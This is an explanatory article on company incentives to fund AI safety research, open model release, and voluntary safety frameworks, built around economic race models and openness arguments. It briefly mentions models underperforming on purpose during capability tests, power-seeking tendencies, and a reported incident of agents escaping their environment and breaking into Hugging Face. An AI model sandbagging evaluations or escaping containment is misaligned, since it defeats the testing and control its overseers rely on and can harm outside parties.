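# Commercial Incentives for AI Safety Research, Open Publication and Voluntary Safety Pledges

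## Safety research, open release and voluntary pledges explained

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also sell them. Each company largely decides for itself how much to spend on making its systems safer, which findings to publish and whether outsiders may download its models. Many of the limits on those decisions are promises the companies wrote themselves. These systems are general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

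The arrangement is recent. In December 2015 OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit with no financial obligations. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). In September 2023 companies began to publish written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. By 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests against the public good (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

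### Dual use, externalities and public goods

A dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. About 50 organisations used it to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. An intruder needs the same skill. The two uses differ mainly in what happens after a flaw is found. A defender has to verify, report and repair each flaw, which Anthropic described as the bottleneck, while an attacker needs only one that has not yet been repaired. Much of the argument about open release is therefore about who gets a capability first, and how long before everyone else.

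An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the firm has little reason to count it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives the example of a system that lets users create intimate images of real people without their consent. The company earns a fee and the user gets the image, but the person depicted bears the harm. Companies have even less incentive to prevent such harm when it is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Courts can make the company bear some of the cost, but it is uncertain how well existing liability law fits, because a developer, an application builder and a user may all share responsibility.

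Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows the same boundary from the company's side. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, pointed out how little of the document concerns the risks to everyone else. This is not a sign of bad faith, because a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it does illustrate that a company has a duty to itemise investors' potential losses and not the public's.

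A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, and one person's use leaves no less for others. If a company publishes a method for training models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, a rival can copy it the next day, and people who never bought anything from either company are safer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result as free-riding, in which each company or state spends too little on safety because it benefits from the others' spending but bears the full cost of its own.

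Their classification also shows why secrecy matters. They distinguish public goods from club goods, which are just as inexhaustible but which an owner can exclude people from. A safety method that a company keeps to itself is a club good, and publication makes it a public good. The lower risk of catastrophe from using the method is a public good whether or not the company publishes the method, since nobody can exclude others from that benefit.

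### Two kinds of safety research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, from reducing everyday errors to preventing catastrophe. Some of it also makes a model easier to sell, by reducing its mistakes and helping it follow instructions more closely. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique. Delaney, Guest and Williams judged in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that its largest benefit to companies was a much more helpful model.

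Other safety research lowers risks that everyone bears. These include catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A company whose research makes such an event slightly less likely pays the full cost of that research but receives only a small share of the benefit.

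Delaney and colleagues assessed companies' incentives to pursue each line of research by three criteria: reputation, regulation and usefulness to customers. Research on power-seeking, a model's tendency to gather money or other resources as a means to whatever goal it has, did poorly on all three. The danger lay mostly in future systems, so the gain in reputation was small. Many ways of seeking power are legal, so regulation provides little incentive, although liability for a serious accident might still give companies a reason to act. The research could also make the product worse, because it might restrain the planning and persistence that a model needs to manage a supply chain, for example.

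Much work falls between these extremes, and Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary even between safety research and research that makes models more capable. Robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs, makes it harder to extract weapons advice from a model and also opens markets such as surgery and driverless cars. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, attracts technical recruits and may help engineers design better models, though most customers never see it. Companies benefit from having tests for dangerous capabilities, because regulators and the public ask for evidence of safety, but they also benefit if those tests are easy to pass. Counting safety papers is therefore little help in understanding incentives unless the papers are sorted by who benefits.

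Delaney and colleagues sorted the research in 2024, and parts of that sorting may already be out of date. Companies now sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little oversight. Customers have reason to complain when an agent oversteps its instructions, so there may now be commercial demand for some research on loss of control. The wider trend may run the other way, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that business incentives increasingly shape what the leading companies study. Incentives are not the only influence, as concern about large-scale risk helped motivate the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis, partly because rising financial stakes might erode them.

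### The steps of openness

Open publication means making research results, methods, code or data available to anyone. Access to a working model is separate and comes in degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) proposed six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The steps below start with the products of research.

| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
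|---|---|---|
| Paper | A description of methods and results | The official copy; readers keep the idea |
| Code | Programs for training or running a model | The official copy |
| Data | The material from which the model learned | The official copy |
| Paid access through an interface | Answers from a model that stays on the company's computers | Access, at any time; users keep the answers |
| Downloadable weights | The trained model, to run and modify | The official copy |
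| Full open source | Weights, code, data and documentation, with freedom to use, change and share them | The official copy |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its data and code are public. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who release weights withhold the training data or code, or restrict how the model can be used. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without their training code and under a licence that restricts their use, as Bengio and colleagues note.

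The steps also differ in what the recipient still has to pay for. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even complete code and data are directly useful mainly to those who can afford the computing. A recipient who has the weights does not need to repeat that training. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, for example to serve speakers of a minority language or to remove its refusals.

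Only paid access is largely reversible. A company that hosts its own model can close an account, repair a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. It cannot undo distillation, in which a customer uses the model's answers to train another model to imitate it. A developer has far less control over weights it has released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved the files can keep running and sharing them, and the developer cannot make anyone install a repaired version. The same is true of code and data. Retracting a paper does even less, since its readers already know what was in it.

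Developers therefore use two cautious forms of release. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. In a restricted release, only chosen users get the model, usually so that defenders have it first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The partners used the model through a paid interface, so Anthropic could still cut them off. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which would end the partners' head start.

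Withholding a model's weights as a precaution also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model far more freely than a hosted one, poorer institutions can build on it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Solaiman described the choice as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks. The balance of benefits and risks for a given model depends partly on its marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, and partly on the capability gap, the time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

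### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. The most detailed kind is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea. Frameworks are built around thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt.

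A hypothetical company worries that its models could break into the control systems of water utilities. It builds a simulated utility network and has each new model attack it twenty times before release. Under the company's framework, if a model breaks in two or more times, the company may offer it only to security teams whose identity it has checked. Otherwise, it may sell the model to anyone. The spring model never gets in, so the company puts it on general sale. The autumn model gets in five times, so the company has to cancel the public launch and offer the model only to the checked teams.

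Even this simple scheme can go wrong in several ways. Twenty attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds in breaking in on an average of one attempt in ten would stay below the threshold in about 39 per cent of such tests, and a real attacker could make more than twenty attempts. The testers may also give the model poor tools, or the model may perform below its ability during testing, which researchers have observed in experiments. Some companies allow for this by setting an alert level below the threshold.

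Few real thresholds can be measured so easily. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set one at a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone at the company has to decide what counts as significant. Two smaller developers, Magic and xAI, relied more on numerical test scores. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power.

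Most frameworks also cover how to protect weights from theft, when to run tests and how to oversee the whole process. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development, and all twelve included a procedure for changing the framework itself. That procedure most affects how binding the promise is, because nothing in a purely voluntary scheme would stop the invented company's managers from raising the threshold from two break-ins to six after seeing the autumn result. California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to such documents, so some parts of them are no longer voluntary.

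### Three questions and the evidence on them

This section covers when profit and safety research align, how open publication and the release of model weights affect the risks from AI, and how well voluntary commitments hold when keeping them is costly. On the last question, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay on the eve of Anthropic's listing that the real test comes if and when public benefit becomes expensive.

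Each kind of evidence on these questions has its own weakness. An economic model, for instance of companies racing to release first, shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether real companies meet them. Counts of published papers miss whatever a company keeps private, and Delaney and colleagues warn that research on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay unpublished. An experiment can prove that someone could strip the safeguards from a model, but not how many people do. The record of released models comes closer to measuring actual harm, but investigators often cannot tell which model a criminal used, and a year with little reported harm from weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. Studies that score companies against their pledges depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Case reports show how individual companies behave under pressure, though the cases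 that become public are hardly a random sample. Other industries offer decades of outcomes, but applying them to AI relies on an analogy. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under study, so it helps that Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every reference from a for-profit AI company or from a team made up mostly of company employees. A company usually does itself some harm by reporting its own model's failure, which makes such reports easier to believe than reports of success.

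## Economic models of when profit pays for safety

Economists and AI researchers have modelled two situations. In one, companies race for a prize so large that being first matters more than almost anything else. In the other, companies sell AI services to customers who can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Profit pays for a fair amount of safety in the market but much less in the race. Most of the models use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In equilibrium, a company that wants to be careful will be careful only if that is its best response to what its rivals do.

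### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams that each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

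A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a team to close by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s, and then one cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own. The cut also adds danger in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 −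 μ/(en), which falls to zero when μ reaches en. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so expects to suffer less from its own carelessness.

How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak and more care if it is strong. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or at 1 if the lead is larger than e. Any more safety would tempt the second team to undercut it on safety. The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ = 2.

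| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk in this model is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, which surprised the model's designers. Whether private or public knowledge is riskier varies. With private knowledge, a risky win requires the winner to be weak, which means that every team was weak. With public knowledge, it requires only that the best two teams be close in skill, which is more common when skill counts for a lot. When skill counts for little and enmity is low, private knowledge can be riskier. For example, with two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with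 public knowledge.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it slightly. With private knowledge, e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still favoured encouraging teams to merge in most situations. They also recommended building trust, because lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

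A little behavioural evidence suggests that losing ground makes players reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum all appeared to affect how recklessly people played. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and the risk in the game was private, so it fell only on the player who took it. The experiment therefore fits the idea that weak teams gamble, but it did not test how people behave when a disaster would hit all the players.

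### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom, but it slows the firm down and makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

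If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once it arrives goes up. Dziuda contrasted this with the usual presumption that more competition gives better results, according to an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

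The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets they expect a loss but race anyway, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of the prize and still be exposed to a disaster caused by another firm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by another method, treating AI development as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone. It defines a "suicide region" of conditions in which firms invest as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

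The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also lower the risk of doom because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, but in a crowded market they raise it. Restrictions on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. According to the paper, a public project that puts safety before speed could also help by encouraging private rivals to be more cautious. These results depend considerably on the assumption of a fixed pool of resources. In practice, a new AI company often brings its own investors, so total funding tends to grow with the number of firms.

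### A worked race

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler race, which is an illustration and not any paper's model. Each of n firms puts a share s of its effort into speed. Firm i wins with probability sᵢ/S, where S is the sum of all the shares, and a winner causes disaster with probability equal to its own share. A safe win pays the winner 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Firm i's expected payoff is its chance of a safe win minus the total chance of disaster:

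[sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) − (s₁² + … + sₙ²)] / S

If firm i raises its share slightly, it wins more often but is more dangerous when it wins. If all firms choose the same share s, the net gain to any one firm from raising its own share slightly is zero when s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share put into speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
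| 5 | 28.6% | −0.14 |

Five firms would all be better off if none of them raced. But if one firm leaves the race, the other four settle at a risk of 27.3 per cent, and the firm that left still bears that risk with no chance of the prize. Leaving would give it a payoff of −0.27, so it stays in the race.

Suppose two firms promise each other to hold s at 0.1. The risk halves to 10 per cent and each firm's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.35. But a firm that quietly raises s to 0.15 gets 0.38 while its rival's payoff drops to 0.23, so the promise fails unless something enforces it.

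A promise that a firm cannot break, by contrast, slows its rival too, even if the rival promises nothing. If the first firm binds itself to 0.1, the second firm's best reply is about 0.155, slower than the 0.20 it would otherwise choose. The risk falls to 13 per cent. The firm that bound itself gets 0.22, slightly more than in the unrestrained race, and its rival gets 0.38. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found, in their own model, that a credible commitment by one firm leads the others to slow down and can leave everyone better off.

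The illustration assumes that delay has no drawbacks, so two firms that both moved extremely slowly would get nearly 0.5 each, the best joint result available. Real companies have to pay wages and interest in the meantime, and the public may be waiting for the technology's benefits. The illustration therefore exaggerates what firms gain by slowing down together.

### How far one company's restraint goes

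*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race with an explicit timetable and suggests that restraint by a single company achieves only part of what a common rule would. Three companies choose how much of their computing to put into making models more capable. A fixed share goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that gets there earlier wins more of the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

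In Gan's model, going slower helps because safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later AI model less dangerous. Racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for every company, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and their response depends on how the prize is structured. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every company.

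Racing is riskier than following the common rule because each company wants to win and because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk, but the figure depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a version of the model where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Liability addresses the second cause by making a company count more of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

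Gan does not offer these percentages as estimates of real danger. The starting values of 18 months and 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The size of the result also depends on how much delay is acceptable. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a regulator who limits both the delay and the loss of service to customers. Under those limits, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, and rules that also cut capability research lower it by at most one more percentage point.

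### The objection that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not serve even the racer's own interest, because the rewards are smaller than advocates think and racing makes opponents more likely to race. The paper rejects the view, common among people who defend racing, that it is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected.

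Whether the description fits depends on how bad a disaster is compared with the prize. The two-firm illustration shows this when each firm has only two choices, a slow speed of 0.1 or a fast speed of 0.2. The table shows one firm's payoff as the cost of disaster rises.

| Cost of disaster to each firm | Both slow | Fast against a slow rival | Slow against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
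| 1 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.40 |

At a cost of 1, a firm does better by going fast whether its rival is fast or slow, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 2, a firm does best by matching its rival's speed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Both firms can then stay slow without the threat of punishment, provided each is confident that the other will. At a cost of 4, a firm does better by going slow whatever its rival does.

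*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar pattern when two firms can speed up, pause and resume over time. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is ahead of it. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with the threshold, and at high risk, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed competition between AI developers in 2019 without a formal model, while the newer paper uses one to specify when cooperation can last.

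A disaster in that model costs the firms only their future profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else, so the model is a fairly hard test of whether self-interest is enough. But the model also makes restraint easier by assuming that the firm in second place keeps earning money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes instead that the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that even an existential risk does not hold firms back. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a company expects to have left if it comes second.

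Information about rivals also has a different effect once firms can respond to it. In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, information about a close rival only intensifies competition. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh also studied the decision to stop for good in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster. When news travels faster, the first firm to stop loses less by stopping, but each firm is also tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

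Trust matters for the same reason. If a firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or never. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to back a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. One would expect these answers from players in a stag hunt, but giving them also carries little risk while no such agreement is on offer.

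### Why companies may ask for rules on themselves

A company in a race can want a rule that it would not follow alone, because the rule also slows its rivals and so reduces its chance of winning less than acting alone would. UChicago Harris reported Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, since shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This would also explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, and it is relevant to broken promises such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

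In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But industry insiders told Mills that the AI race and the push for safety may be impossible to reconcile (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

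Critics argue that leading firms ask for regulation to protect their profits from newcomers. The race models do not rule this out, and several imply that fewer competitors would be safer, which would also suit the companies already in front. A firm might ask for regulation either to make the race safer or to protect its profits, so the content of the proposed rule is better evidence of its motive than the request. A limit on how fast the leaders can develop AI would constrain them, while a licence that only a large company can afford would burden them little.

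### Errors that customers notice

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary product errors and reaches a much more favourable view of competition. In its setup, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

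The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each client then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides whether to pay for extra training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. Safety training uses data, such as examples of questions the model should refuse. The model represents a client's cost per unit of sales as

a + b/Nᵝ

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind the client's version of the model. The number a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for errors, and β sets how quickly the errors fall as data accumulates. The provider's training helps every client, although its data is less suited to each client's particular task.

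Clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from other agencies. It counts that business as a gain, although much of it is only a transfer within the industry. With five clients, fairly similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give an amount of safety data about 53 per cent above the level that maximises industry profit, provided the clients do some of the training themselves.

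With the same numbers, the clients still invest less in safety than would maximise market welfare, which is consumers' benefits plus industry profit. Even that measure leaves out the direct harm that errors do to consumers. Competition can also reduce profits so much that clients invest less.

A safer model benefits all of a provider's clients, but the provider bargains with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit in fees. It may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, even when its clients would together be willing to pay more. Tsoy found that subscription fees encourage the provider to invest more than usage-based charges do. A binding minimum standard raises safety, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or lead clients not to use the model. These results assume perfect enforcement.

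Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, which largely explains why its results conflict with those of the race models. A travel agency loses its own customers when its chatbot makes mistakes, so it has a private reason to fix them. In a race, much of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and rivals can cause one too. The race models also assume that effort spent on safety reduces a firm's chance of winning. In Tsoy's model, there is no prize for finishing first, and extra safety data does not make the language model less useful.

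*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes much the same distinction in practice. It predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but argues that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports fit the theory, but a company can also rush a test for other reasons, such as poor planning.

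### When outside safety work replaces what companies would have paid for

If companies already have reasons to fund some safety research, a charity or government that funds the same work may mostly be saving them money. Suppose a company is losing customers because its agents don't follow instructions reliably, and it would pay to fix the problem. A charity that develops a solution first may deliver the benefit a few months earlier, but the company would have paid for the solution anyway.

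Tsoy's model has an exact version of this inside the supply chain. As long as a client is still doing some safety training, it cuts its own effort by one unit for every effective unit the provider supplies. If a client wants 100 units and the provider supplies 30, the client adds only 70, and the total remains 100. Extra help raises the total only once it exceeds what the client wanted. An outside charity that gave away finished safety data would have the same effect on that client.

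A second version of the argument is that safety work that prevented only limited accidents might also remove the pressure to prepare for worse ones, because visible accidents make companies and governments take risk more seriously. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. This version is weaker because limited accidents also hurt people, and nobody can count on a warning leading to useful action or on a small accident coming before a large one.

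Neither version applies well to research that no company would buy. In the ranking by Delaney and colleagues, work on power-seeking scored poorly on all three commercial incentives, so outside funding for it displaces little company spending. The form of the help also matters. In Tsoy's model, a client buys more safety data when the data is cheaper to collect and use. Halving that cost raises the amount a client wants by about 41 per cent when β = 1. An outside group that gives companies a finished fix may therefore replace their spending, while one that finds a cheaper way to make fixes can lead companies to make more of them.

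## Arguments and models about publishing AI research

A company that is well ahead in the race to develop AI can take time to work on safety. Publishing its research shrinks that lead because rivals copy what they read, but it also lets outsiders find faults in the work. Published research can help both criminals and the people trying to stop them. Which effect is largest depends on what a developer publishes and when.

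### Openness and the leader's room to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately, first for the near future and then for the period when someone might build AI far more capable than people. The journal *Global Policy* published a version in 2017.

| What a developer discloses | Near term | Long term |
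|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good | Good, if little else leaks out with them |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Good, because it can build trust |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may sharpen |
| Science and source code | Good | Probably harmful late in a race, less so early on |

In the near term, sharing software and ideas spreads their benefits, since they cost almost nothing to copy. A law that forced every company to share could slow research, because some companies invest in the hope of profiting from secrets. But a single company that chose to share more would probably speed research up. It might also have selfish reasons to share, since good researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and a firm can give software away to sell support for it.

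The long-term worry is that open publication could leave the leading developer too little time for safety work. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A leader with close rivals cannot stop for long without losing its place, but it may need to. Bostrom imagined safety work that takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader that was a year ahead could do that work, but if it was only a month ahead, a less careful developer would overtake it.

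The first step holds better for ideas than for finished systems, because a published algorithm helps only rivals that can afford the training, while released weights help many more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which teams' capabilities are public, a release that halved the leader's lead would also halve the leader's level of safety, unless the lead was very large.

Developers are more likely to lose the option to pause as the field grows. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 per cent with three rivals and 88 per cent with twenty. But willingness also depends on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh found that two closely matched firms both hold back when the risk is high enough. The argument is therefore most convincing where developers disagree about the risk or hide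 their progress from each other.

Nobody has settled the technical question of how much safety work has to wait until the end. If researchers can do nearly all of it in advance, on weaker systems, a leader needs only a short pause, so a shrinking lead matters less.

Openness has a safety benefit as well as these costs. Developers get much more feedback on what a system can do than on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking more easily distorts their beliefs about safety. Outside reviewers can correct those beliefs, and they may care more than insiders do about safety as a public good. Openness could instead reduce safety at an unusually careful developer, because it would let in less careful people, but Bostrom added that most groups will probably think they are unusually careful.

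If advanced AI is a long way off, a developer could publish now and close later, because anything it publishes today will have spread by the final stage anyway. But part of the appeal of openness is that rivals have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits of AI, and a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything. OpenAI followed roughly this path. It began in 2015 with a promise of open research, and in its 2018 charter it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as quoted in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

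Openness also affects who would control advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Openness makes a monopoly less likely and can help small teams, an effect that can be illustrated with a simple formula of Bostrom's. Suppose an AI needs three key ideas, and that in some period a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding each one while a team of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If both have to find all three in secret, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, it is only about 7 times as likely. But developers who start from the same published code may all build systems with the same flaw, and it would be harder to agree on limits in a world with many AI powers.

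How much these considerations matter depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want AI's benefits early, and openness may hasten them a little. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should worry more about a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing, so the tighter race should matter more to them.

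Even the two most favourable conclusions are conditional. Safety methods can be hard to separate from methods that improve a product, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. And a company loses nothing by publishing admirable goals. Its rivals have better reason to believe it means them if the companies have a stake in each other's success, for example by holding each other's shares, as Bostrom suggested.

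### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Besides the problem of competition between developers, a published result can help someone who wants to do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a result helps attackers more than defenders. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a result that reduces security may still be worth publishing.

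Publishing research does little to help attackers if they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from other attackers. It also does little if they never read the paper or lack the money or skill to use it. Some defensive results help attackers as well. For example, a forger can study the design of a forgery detector to learn what to avoid.

The people who gain most are therefore those who can use a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The invented figures below illustrate it. The last column is the chance of being able to use the result, multiplied by the chance of not having found it independently.

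| Attacker | Could use the result | Would have found it anyway | Added chance of a usable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Skilled criminal group | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| State agency | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

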